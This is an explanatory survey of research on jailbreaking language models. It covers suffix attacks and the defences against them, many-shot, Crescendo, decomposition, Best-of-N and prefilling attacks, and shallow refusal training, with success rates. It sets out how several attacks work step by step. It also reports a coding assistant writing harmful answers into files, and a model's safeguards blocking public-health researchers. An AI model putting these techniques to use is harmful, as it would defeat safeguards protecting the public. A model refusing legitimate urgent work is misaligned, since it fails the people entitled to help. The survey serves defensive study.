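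Two other defences tested in the same paper worked less well. One split the prompt's tokens into smaller pieces, which cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52% but raised that of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. The researchers suggested that the models had learned to refuse requests only when the text was split in the usual way, which fits Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation. The other defence trained a model on harmful prompts written by people, but GCG suffixes still worked about 95% of the time. Training on GCG suffixes would have been a fairer test, but generating enough of them required too much computation.

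### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that randomly changing 10% of a suffix's characters could reduce GCG's success rate to below 1%, and it bases a defence on this fragility. The defender doesn't know which part of a prompt is the suffix, so SmoothLLM makes several copies of the whole prompt and changes random characters in each. The model answers every copy, a judge decides which answers are jailbroken, and the system returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

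The vote makes the defence more reliable if most altered copies lead to refusals. Suppose there are five copies and the model refuses each one independently with probability r. The probability that at least three are refusals is

10r³(1 − r)² + 5r⁴(1 − r) + r⁵

The majority refuses 94% of the time if r = 0.8, but only 6% of the time if r = 0.2, which is worse than using a single altered copy. Voting amplifies whatever the model tends to do with altered prompts, so it helps when typing errors break the attack but can do harm when the attack survives them.

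Robey and colleagues used a general form of this calculation to give SmoothLLM a guarantee. They assumed that a suffix stops working if at least k of its characters change and keeps working if fewer do, which they called a simplifying assumption. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposed a probabilistic version of the guarantee. Neither version covers a jailbreak that has no fragile suffix.

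In tests, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The researchers also tried an adaptive attack. Because random character changes block the gradient, they ran GCG against a stand-in with a usable gradient, then tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These did no better than ordinary suffixes. That is useful evidence, but image defences that blocked gradients had also looked strong until somebody found a better approximation.

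The defence multiplies the computation needed for each answer by the number of copies, and the typing errors make the model somewhat less accurate. With twenty copies and 5% of characters changed, Vicuna's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77% to 72%.

### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) argued that stronger attacks would keep defeating defences supported only by good test results. They wanted a guarantee that would also cover attacks nobody had yet invented.

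Their method, erase-and-check, uses a filter that labels text harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, up to a limit of d erased tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the system blocks the prompt.

To prove the guarantee, let P be a harmful request that the filter recognises, and let the attacker add any suffix of up to d tokens. One of the shortened versions is then exactly P, so the filter will flag it, however the attacker found the suffix and however much computing power the search used. The researchers could therefore measure what share of harmful requests the guarantee covers by running the filter on the plain requests alone. It covered 92% of them with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% with a small classifier trained for the purpose. With a limit of twenty tokens, the Llama 2 version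 correctly labelled 97% of safe prompts and the classifier version 98%.

The guarantee covers additions to a request that the filter already recognises. It does not cover a request that the attacker has reworded, translated or turned into a story, because deleting tokens from such a prompt never recovers the original. It also does not cover suffixes longer than d, and extending it beyond suffixes takes many more runs of the filter. Checking for up to twenty added tokens at the end of a prompt takes 21 runs. If the attacker can insert a block of that length anywhere in a 100-token prompt, it takes around 2,000. If the attacker can scatter the added tokens, checking for just three takes more than 160,000.

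Kumar and colleagues also offered faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts. These work well against GCG but don't provide the guarantee.

### Attacks that people could read

By the end of 2023, researchers had automated the search for jailbreaks made of ordinary sentences. Three attacks became standard:

- PAIR has an attacking model rewrite a request repeatedly, guided by the target's replies and a judge's scores.
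- TAP extends this into a branching search. The attacking model writes several variations at each stage, and the program drops those that have strayed from the request or scored badly.
- AutoDAN breeds prompts. It starts with hand-written jailbreaks, recombines and rewords them, and keeps the versions that make an agreeing reply most likely. It needs white-box access to calculate that likelihood. (A second attack with the same name builds readable text one token at a time.)

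PAIR and TAP need only black-box access and far fewer queries than GCG, which by default uses about 256,000 to find one suffix. The paper that introduced PAIR is titled "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries". All four researchers behind SmoothLLM also worked on PAIR, which came out in the same month.

Their own tests show how much the defences depended on attacks being gibberish. SmoothLLM and a perplexity filter each reduced GCG's success rate to nearly zero. Against PAIR, the perplexity filter reduced the success rate by only 32% relative to undefended models. SmoothLLM reduced it by 60%, but the effect varied greatly between models, from a 29-fold cut on GPT-3.5 to only a halving on Vicuna and GPT-4. Perplexity filters were even less effective against later readable attacks. *PAPILLON*, which mutates readable prompts, reports that Alon and Kamfonas's filter lowered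 its success rate by less than 10% in nearly all cases.

The evidence on AutoDAN, a name shared by two attacks, is less clear. Kumar and colleagues wrote that both could get past perplexity filters by producing natural-looking text. But *LatentBreak* (2025) found that a filter with a ten-token window reduced the success rates of both GCG and AutoDAN to nearly zero across 13 models. Presumably AutoDAN's prompts contained some odd stretches within a long, readable template, so a filter that averaged over the whole prompt would miss them but a windowed filter would not. *LatentBreak*'s own attack, which keeps the prompt meaningful throughout, still succeeded in a substantial share of attempts. A windowed filter can therefore catch some readable-looking attacks if they weren't designed to evade it.

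*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) kept SmoothLLM's vote but replaced the typing errors with paraphrases, summaries and other rewrites. It reported better results against PAIR and AutoDAN. But a readable jailbreak works through its meaning, which a faithful rewrite preserves.

### What the filters stopped and what their authors concluded

The filters did stop unmodified GCG suffixes. This was useful because such suffixes could be universal, and anyone could paste them into a chatbot without knowing how they worked. The filters also made attacking harder. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), low perplexity became "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy".

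The researchers drew different conclusions from these successes. Jain and colleagues were surprised that simple filters worked so much better for text than for images, and attributed the difference to the weakness of the available search methods. They wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." Robey and colleagues set out requirements for a defence against any jailbreak and presented SmoothLLM as the best available against four attacks, three of which used suffixes. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee held against unseen attacks, as they claimed, but only those that added tokens to a recognisable request.

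The search methods did improve. Six months after Jain and colleagues' paper, *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) tested defences on the deliberately easy task of stopping a model from ever writing the word "purple". A perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary suffixes from natural prompts. But when the researchers searched for suffixes with the filter in mind, they found ones with far lower perplexity than natural prompts. This shows that machine-made suffixes need not look improbable, but not that the same search would defeat every filter, because getting a model to write a harmless word may be easier than getting it to explain how to build a weapon.

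These defenders knew what had happened with image classifiers. Jain and colleagues discussed that history at length, and Robey and colleagues called adaptive attacks the gold standard. But the adaptive attacks they ran on the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM were variations on GCG and had the same difficulty producing readable text. The gap was already visible, because users had been sharing jailbreaks in plain English since December 2022, and a filter for improbable text was not designed to catch them.

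In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues tested these defences against 100 readable jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six recent open models, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6. They did not adapt the prompts to any of the defences. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 11.5% with a perplexity filter. The erase-and-check result stayed the same however much of the prompt the program deleted, as one would expect if the attack did not depend on any block of text that could be removed.

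The perplexity filter flagged nothing in 3,000 checks, so it cannot have caused the small improvement. With the filter in place, the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 still fell from 24% to 11%. The paper also found that SmoothLLM made Phi-4 less safe, raising the rate from 24% to 38%, but that change is about the same size as the drop under the filter, which casts doubt on the finding. The differences between models were much larger. Four of the six refused all 100 prompts without any added defence, while IBM's Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

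## 2024: long prompts, long conversations and repeated attempts

The defences of 2023 examined one prompt at a time, and most safety tests gave the model one short request and one chance to answer. In 2024, researchers showed that an attacker could succeed with a very long prompt (many-shot jailbreaking), a multi-turn conversation (Crescendo) or repeated attempts after refusals (Best-of-N). None of these attacks needs a machine-generated suffix or access to the model's weights.

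### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

During 2023, the largest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. Before that, attackers could fit only a few examples of the behaviour they wanted into a prompt, and refusal training worked well enough against those.

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues filled a single long prompt with a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then put the real request at the end. Five examples had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently, on tasks from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. In a test of malign personality traits, the attack worked on all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, with about 128 examples.

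The examples did not have to cover the subject of the final request if they were varied enough. Requests involving deception still succeeded when the examples came from every other category of harm, but not when they all concerned discrimination. An attacker seeking dangerous information therefore doesn't need samples of it to write the prompt.

The effect grew with the number of examples, n, according to a power law:

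−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability of a particular harmful answer, and E is the average over many requests. C sets how strongly the model resists at the start, α sets how quickly the examples reduce that resistance, and K is a limit below which no number of examples can reduce it. If K is zero, the law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, where C determines the line's height and α determines its slope.

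For a single request with made-up values of C = 8, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the probability of the harmful answer is about 0.03% with one example, 37% with 64 and 61% with 256. If extra training doubles C to 16, the probability with one example falls to about 0.00001%, which would look like an excellent result in a test that used short prompts. But with 256 examples it is still 37%, so the attacker only needs a prompt four times as long to reach the probability that 64 examples gave before.

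Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during ordinary safety training, then trained models specifically to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts with up to ten examples. Both kinds of fine-tuning raised the curve, but neither made it noticeably less steep. After the targeted training, the models still learned from harmful examples at about the same rate as before.

The researchers attribute the attack's success to in-context learning, a model's general ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Safety training makes the model less inclined to give a harmful answer at the start, so the attack needs more examples, but the training doesn't change how quickly the model learns from them. The researchers found similar power laws on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, which supports their explanation but doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. They left a direct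 test for later work. If they are right, a developer could understand this attack quite well and still struggle to stop it, because removing the mechanism might also remove an ability that makes the model useful.

Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster from the examples, so attacks on them needed fewer. Limiting prompt length would stop the longest attacks, but it would also stop people from giving a model long documents. Even with a limit, an attacker could partly compensate for having fewer examples by adding another jailbreak, such as an instruction to begin its reply agreeably.

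Changing the prompt worked better as a defence than fine-tuning. With 205 examples, the attack succeeded on 61% of the requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals at the front reduced this only to 54%, but putting a warning before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. The warning closely resembled the reminder that Xie and colleagues had tested on ChatGPT. The researchers did not measure how much the warning harmed ordinary use, and described the result as a reason for more testing.

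### Small steps through a conversation

In *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, all of Microsoft, introduced a multi-turn attack called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless question about the topic of the harmful request, such as its history. In each new message, the attacker asks for a little more and refers back to what the model has just written. If the model refuses, the attacker deletes that message and tries a milder one. The attacker may never state the full harmful request in any message.

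To see why the earlier messages mattered, the researchers used three messages to try to get Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. Replies that began with "I" were usually refusals, so they estimated the chance of compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" instead. After the first two messages, the model had a 99.9% chance of complying with the third. The chance fell to 17.3% if they left out the first message, and to below 1% if they kept both earlier messages but named the word in the third instead of referring back to it.

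So the model complied mainly because of text it had written itself. The chance of compliance rose as the researchers restored the model's previous answer sentence by sentence, and it still reached nearly 100% when they removed the most influential sentence. No single phrase was responsible, which leaves little for a filter to detect. This experiment covered one mild task on one model, so it doesn't establish that the same process explains Crescendo's success on dangerous requests.

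The researchers then automated the attack by having GPT-4 write the messages. They ran it ten times on each of 50 harmful tasks, allowing up to ten rounds per run.

| Attack | GPT-4, average run | GPT-4, at least one success in ten | Gemini Pro, average run | Gemini Pro, at least one success in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
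| Many-shot | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

In a further test on 15 tasks and five models, most successful attacks needed fewer than five messages. The comparison with many-shot jailbreaking is rough because the researchers had to rebuild that attack with about 100 examples from another source. GPT-4 judged the results, although people checked the highest-scoring ones. In a single run of Crescendo, the attacker could retract refused messages up to ten times, so the 56.2% success rate is not the chance of success in one uninterrupted conversation.

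Crescendo did best on tasks such as political misinformation, where an acceptable article and a forbidden one may differ mainly in their slant. Requests for a toxin recipe or explicit sexual content were harder. Two defences that surround each message with reminders, including Xie and colleagues' self-reminder, lowered Crescendo's success rate against GPT-4 on some of the hard tasks but made little difference on several easier ones. Allowing Crescendo more rounds and retractions recovered some of the lost successes.

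Russinovich and colleagues pointed out that all the benchmarks of the time used single messages. Adding recorded conversations does not easily fix this, since each message depends on the model's last reply. When they replayed successful conversations on a different model, many still worked, but they did worse than attacks written for that model, and on two of the hardest tasks they almost never succeeded. A static test can therefore badly understate the risk from multi-turn attacks. Human testers later used long conversations to break defences that had done well against automated attacks.

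### Splitting a task into harmless parts

Checking each of the attacker's messages separately can miss Crescendo, because the purpose only becomes clear from their order. Checking the model's replies is more likely to catch it, since the conversation usually ends with a harmful reply. When the researchers tried Crescendo by hand on Google's Gemini service, its output filter intervened on two of the ten tasks after the model had complied.

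Decomposition can also get past that check. The attacker divides a task into harmless parts, obtains each one separately and then combines them. Someone preparing a fake login page, for example, might ask how to reproduce a page's layout, how companies word password-reset emails and how to send email in bulk. Many honest people ask each of these questions, so a model that refused them all would be nearly useless, and there is no single answer that it should have withheld.

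The attacker can also put each part in a new conversation. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the hackers whose logs Cisco Talos analysed in August 2026 did this. Even a filter that checks whole conversations would then check only one part at a time, so some companies now monitor all the queries from an account. More refusal training would not obviously help, because the model would be right to answer each question if somebody else asked it.

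### Trying again

An attacker can resend a refused request, so even a model that refuses 99 times out of 100 may be unsafe. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that relies on repeated attempts. A program makes small random changes to a request, such as altering its capital letters or scrambling characters, while keeping it readable. It sends the versions to the model one after another until a judge finds a harmful answer or the program reaches its limit of N tries. The prompts look untidy, but the program does not search for any particular string.

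The researchers tested the attack on 159 harmful requests. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a single plain try succeeded on 0.6% of them, while Best-of-N succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. With GPT-4o it reached 89% at 10,000 tries, and it succeeded on at least half the requests with each of the eight models in the text experiments. People reviewed every apparent success, but they counted an answer as a success if it contained any relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete.

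Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) with another power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, b is about 0.28, based on the figures at 100 and 10,000 tries, so each tenfold increase in tries cuts −log(ASR) nearly in half. The researchers used the law to predict the success rate at 10,000 text tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. A developer could use the same method to estimate the success rate of an attacker who can make more tries, instead of reporting the result of a single attempt.

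The success rate rose only from 41% after 100 tries to 78% after 10,000 because some requests are much harder than others. If every request had the same chance per try, the rate after 10,000 tries would have been almost 100%. Suppose instead that half the requests have a 1% chance per try and the other half a 0.01% chance. The overall success rate is then 32% after 100 tries and 82% after 10,000, which is closer to the observed pattern.

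*Escaping Alignment* (2026) explains that averaging over requests with different chances of success can produce a power law even though no individual request follows one. It also disputes that Best-of-N follows a clean power law, and attributes the reported change at large N to the limited size of the datasets. The formula is therefore safer to use for short-range forecasts than as an explanation of how models fail.

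Repeated tries are also not always independent. If an attacker sends identical text to a model that always gives the same reply, 100 tries are no better than one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that for any Best-of-N score, the tries must differ, which requires randomness in either the prompts or the system under attack. In the original experiments, random changes to the prompts supplied much of that randomness. With 500 tries on three leading models, altered prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeated plain ones.

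When the researchers sent the successful prompts again, they produced a harmful answer only about 30% of the time, and there was no clear pattern in which alterations worked. Blocking those prompts would achieve little, because the attacker can generate new ones. Best-of-N was also more effective when combined with other attacks. A many-shot prompt alone succeeded on only 6.3% of requests with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but adding it to Best-of-N reduced the number of tries needed for a 74% success rate from about 6,000 to 274.

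### Conversations in 2026

Newer models refuse single harmful requests much more reliably, but many still comply over several messages. In May 2026, Conley and Chang's *Proprietary Problems* reported Cisco's tests of 15 closed models from five companies. Cisco ran 2,006 single-message attacks on each model and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks in total. Success rates on one kind of test poorly predicted those on the other, as a selection of the results shows.

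| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 65% | 31% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

All three Amazon models resisted attacks better over several messages than in a single message, so conversation does not weaken every model. The two tests used different attacks, and Cisco had deliberately included single-message prompts that often worked, so the difference between the columns does not isolate the effect of the extra messages. Crescendo-style multi-turn attacks succeeded 20% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five strategies in the main comparison, while role-play had the highest, at 30%.

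Conley and Chang tested the models without the filters that a finished product adds, so customers may have had stronger protection. Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings, which are meant to inform its AI Defense product (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In an earlier Cisco test of eight open models, multi-turn attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, between two and ten times the single-message rates, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*.

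In July, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five messages. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported the story under a headline giving a success rate of up to 88%. That figure appears to be the highest result in the May report, which was for Grok across all subjects, rather than a success rate for biological weapons. Constantin also reported that Claude had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. Tighter safeguards on this subject can block people with an urgent and legitimate need.

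### Coding assistants

A coding assistant gives an attacker more opportunities than a chatbot because it works through long tasks and writes files as well as replies. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested the coding assistant GitHub Copilot with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash from Google. They tried 204 harmful requests on each model, for a total of 816 cases.

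When the researchers asked directly in chat, the models gave harmful answers in 8 of the 816 cases. The count was the same when Copilot read the request from a file and when the harmful answer was part of a single code edit. In the full workflow, the researchers asked Copilot to build and improve a program for testing another model's safety. Over about six exchanges, this work led Copilot to write answers to the harmful requests as data in the program's files. It did so in all 816 cases, although the researchers supplied only the questions.

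The three simpler conditions show that neither putting a request in a file nor presenting it as code was enough. Kumar and Maple think the models treated the answers as part of an engineering job, in which refusing would look like a failure to finish. Their experiment suggests that the workflow mattered, but it can't show which part was essential, because they did not remove the stages one at a time.

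Two experts judged every workflow answer specific and usable enough to count as a success, which is a stricter standard than checking for a refusal. Their perfect agreement would be more informative if the answers they rated had included some failures. The results also come from one product between April and June 2026, and the companies behind it can change their models and filters at any time.

The researchers propose inspecting the files an assistant writes, judging the session as a whole, and taking extra care when a user asks for sensitive material to improve a test score. They did not test these defences. Inspecting the files would cover the harmful text, which was there and not in the chat. But professional model testers also build programs that contain harmful requests and answers, so a filter would have to distinguish their work from an attack that imitates it.

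## 2024: refusal turns out to rest on the first few words

Several attacks from 2022 and 2023, including GCG, tried to make a model begin its reply by agreeing. In 2024, researchers found that refusal training had mostly changed the first few words of a reply in the models they examined, which helps explain why this approach worked so well.

### Writing the start of the reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, based on the user's request and the reply so far, then picks one and adds it to the reply. The calculation is the same whether the model or somebody else wrote the earlier part of the reply.

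In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. This is stronger than asking the model to begin with an agreeable opening, because the model can refuse that instruction but can't change words already placed in its reply. When Wei and colleagues tried the instruction alone, Claude always refused.

Anyone who runs an open model can prefill its replies. Anthropic also used to offer prefilling to its customers, and its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing data formats and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefilling, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

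### What refusal training changed

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the base models, which had no such training. The comparison used 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 judged the replies. The trained Llama began 96% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

The researchers tested how much those openings mattered by starting the base models' replies with them. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests on its own, but to only 2% when its reply began with an apology and "I cannot". For Gemma, the figure fell from 85% to 1%. The base models had learned from ordinary text that people who start by declining rarely go on to help. Refusal training could therefore get nearly all of its effect by making a refusal the most likely opening.

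To check whether training had taken this shortcut, the researchers collected harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5. They gave both versions of a model the first part of each answer and compared their predictions for the next token, repeating this at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(k) = Σ p_trained(v) × log(p_trained(v) / p_base(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the model's vocabulary, and both probabilities are conditional on the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. D(k) is zero if the two versions make identical predictions. D(k) was far higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so a trained model already some way into a harmful answer continued it much as the base model would.

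Suppose a base model has a 50% chance of starting a harmful answer and, once it has started, an 80% chance of finishing it, so the chance of a complete answer is 40%. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but leaves the chance of finishing unchanged, the chance of a complete answer falls to 0.08%, and the model looks very safe in an ordinary test. But an attacker who supplies the opening still succeeds 80% of the time.

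Qi and colleagues think this shortcut comes from how developers train models. People who write example replies don't normally write one that begins with harmful instructions and then refuses. In later training, which uses ratings of the model's own replies, nearly all replies to harmful requests already open with a refusal, so the model is rarely penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

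### One weakness behind several attacks

This finding links three attacks that had looked different. Prefilling skips the first few tokens, on which refusal depends. GCG lets the model write those tokens but changes the prompt so that the model is likely to start by agreeing. The 2023 attack by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues generates 392 answers per request, varying the randomness of the output until one answer happens not to open with a refusal.

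If shallow training was the common cause, deeper training should weaken all three attacks. Qi and colleagues tested this by training a model on 256 artificial examples in which a reply starts with part of a harmful answer, then breaks off and refuses. The refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens in half of the training cases and at the start in the other half. They also trained the model to keep its original answers to harmless requests. The table shows the attack success rates on Llama 2 7B Chat.

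| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on requests from the original GCG paper | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, on the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling, on requests from that attack's paper | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful. Its answers to ordinary instructions beat those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

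The researchers changed the supposed cause and all three attacks became weaker, which is better evidence than a correlation. But GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of the requests, and the prefilled text was never longer than the passages the model had learned to recover from.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested longer harmful passages on Gemma 2 and Llama 2 models trained in the same way. With 500 harmful tokens already in the reply, the models refused only about 40% of the time. The training also didn't protect Gemma 2 against AutoDAN, an attack that uses readable text. AutoDAN succeeded 94% of the time with the training and 92% without it. The training made Llama 2 more resistant to attacks of this kind, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

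Shallow training explains why an attacker who gets past the opening of the response usually succeeds, but not why a particular story or persona gets past it. It therefore adds to Wei and colleagues' two causes without replacing them. If a story's premise has led a model to start answering, it may also keep the model from stopping halfway, which might be why the repair failed against AutoDAN.

Others have since trained models to keep refusing further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as a standard method. The gain was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens, and the models resisted prefilling better.

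### A different attack for each model

Two months before Qi and colleagues' paper, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) showed in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that breaking the leading models took little work. They used 50 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the reply the highest possible harmfulness score. In the tests they eventually reported, their attacks succeeded on every request with almost every model, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4 Turbo was an exception, at 96%.

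The researchers' methods were simple, and several targeted the start of the reply. They wrote a prompt by hand and added a suffix where the prompt wasn't enough. To find the suffix, they changed it at random and kept the changes that made an agreeing first word more likely. This required only the token probabilities that OpenAI showed its customers, not gradients. Anthropic didn't show these probabilities, but it allowed prefilling, which let users write the start of the model's reply themselves.

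No single method worked on every model, as some of their results show.

| Model | A method that failed | The method that reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | Hand-written prompt |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Same prompt: 0% | Same prompt with a suffix |
| GPT-4o | Same prompt: 0% | Prompt rewritten for GPT-4o, with a suffix |
| R2D2 | Same prompt with a suffix: 12% | Prompt containing an example, with a suffix |
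| Claude 3 Opus | Prompt and suffix developed on GPT-4: 0% | Prompt with prefilling |

R2D2 is the clearest case for testing each defence with its own attack. Its makers trained it against GCG, which succeeded only 6% of the time in their benchmark. That training covered one form of prompt, a request followed by a suffix. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead put an example of a harmful answer in the prompt, they succeeded on 90% of requests before adding any suffix. For each of the last four models in the table, a developer who tried only the method that failed would have seen a success rate of 12% or less and could have concluded that the model was safe. The researchers warn that testing with even a large collection of fixed attacks can greatly overestimate robustness.

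The 100% figures allow several tries per request, and up to 100 for Claude 2.1, the most resistant Claude model tested. GPT-4 also wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as successes.

### Prefilling on newer models

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tested 50 open models with 23 kinds of prefilled opening, each in five versions. The 179 requests mostly concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A reply counted as a success only if two automatic judges both rated it as substantial help.

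On five of six large recent models, the best single kind of prefilled opening succeeded on between 74% and more than 90% of requests. The exception was the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. When success with any of the openings counted, which gave the attacker 115 chances per request, the success rate approached 100% on the other five models and reached 75% on Qwen3-Next. When the researchers made the same number of attempts without prefilling, most of the models refused far more often, although DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Larger models in the same family were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

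A bare phrase of agreement succeeded only 20% of the time on average across the six models. One that restated the request reached 47%, and the best kind of opening reached 74%. These models could often recover from a single agreeable sentence, which suggests that their refusals depended less on the first few words than those of the 2023 models did. Some models refused at the end of a reply, after setting out the harmful information in their written reasoning. Struppek and colleagues counted those replies as successes, since anyone running an open model can read everything it writes.

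### The model still registers the harm

A model that complies after prefilling might no longer detect that the request is harmful, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) investigated this in four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with some checks on models with 7 and 14 billion. Kwon trained a probe to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations at the last token of the prompt.

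On the smallest Qwen model, prefilling one short agreeing phrase cut refusals from 100% to 3%. The requests that the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.98 on the probe, compared with 0.97 for requests it refused without the attack and 0.06 for harmless ones. Prefilling could not have changed these scores, because a model processes text in order and the probe reads its internal state before the reply begins. The experiment still shows that the model had formed a strong signal of harm, which was not enough to make it refuse. Later work on larger models also looked for separate signals of harm and refusal.

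A monitor that used the probe caught every harmful request in the attack test and flagged none of the harmless instructions. The test was easier than it sounds, because the monitor's input did not include the attack and it only had to separate plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones. An ordinary input filter has the same advantage. The harmful and harmless requests also came from different datasets. The monitor wrongly flagged 12% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, and it gave harmful requests with different wording an average score of only 0.49. Training it on a wider mix of requests made it more sensitive but raised the false positive rate on the dangerous-sounding questions to 64%. It would also be weaker against suffixes and other attacks that change the prompt, because they alter its input.

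Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm signal back into the model's activations. At the best setting, adding it throughout the text made the model refuse 83% of harmful requests under attack, but also 40% of harmless ones. Adding it only to the reply was more selective, with rates of 48% and 12%. In a separate comparison, Kwon added the signal to a short stretch at the start of the reply. Adding it to the first half of that stretch worked as well as adding it to the whole stretch, while adding it to the second half had almost no effect and adding it to the first token alone had little. This supports the idea that refusal depends on the first several words of the reply, rather than the first word alone.

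Another experiment helps explain why the opening has so much influence. Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the prefilled words, and refusals rose from 3% to 24%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other words had no such effect. When he repeated the experiment on a base model with no safety training, its harmful output fell from 64% to 25%. That model had no refusal mechanism to disable, so the prefilled words must have worked mostly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text, as Wei and colleagues had proposed in 2023. This tendency makes the weakness harder to remove, because a useful model has to continue what it has started. It is unknown whether the details hold in the largest models, and the 7-billion-parameter model still refused 24% of requests when given the same phrase.

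### Checking again in the middle of a reply

Any-Depth Alignment, the defence that Zhang and colleagues proposed, repeatedly checks whether to stop a reply while the model is writing it. Chat models mark the start of each reply with a few special tokens, and refusal training teaches them to refuse or comply at that point. The defence inserts the same tokens at intervals during the reply. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens on a side branch, and the system stops the reply if they contain a refusal. In the other, a probe reads the activations at the inserted tokens and stops the reply if they indicate harm.

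When a request is disguised, the probe works better on the reply than on the prompt alone, because a jailbreak can hide the request's purpose but the answer usually has to contain the harmful material. The researchers found that, in a mix of ordinary conversations and jailbreaks, harmful and harmless cases overlapped at the start of the reply and separated as more of the answer appeared.

To test the defence, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, then prefilled other models' replies with up to 2,500 tokens of them. Most undefended models refused almost none of these, while the probe version stopped nearly all of them on every open model tested. The side-branch version needs no access to activations. With a 500-token prefill, it raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%, whereas the undefended model's rate was below 25% at just 100 tokens. On Gemma 2,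 the probe cut the average success rate of the GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP attacks from over 50% to 2%. The probe rarely stopped harmless replies, and each check took about 25 milliseconds.

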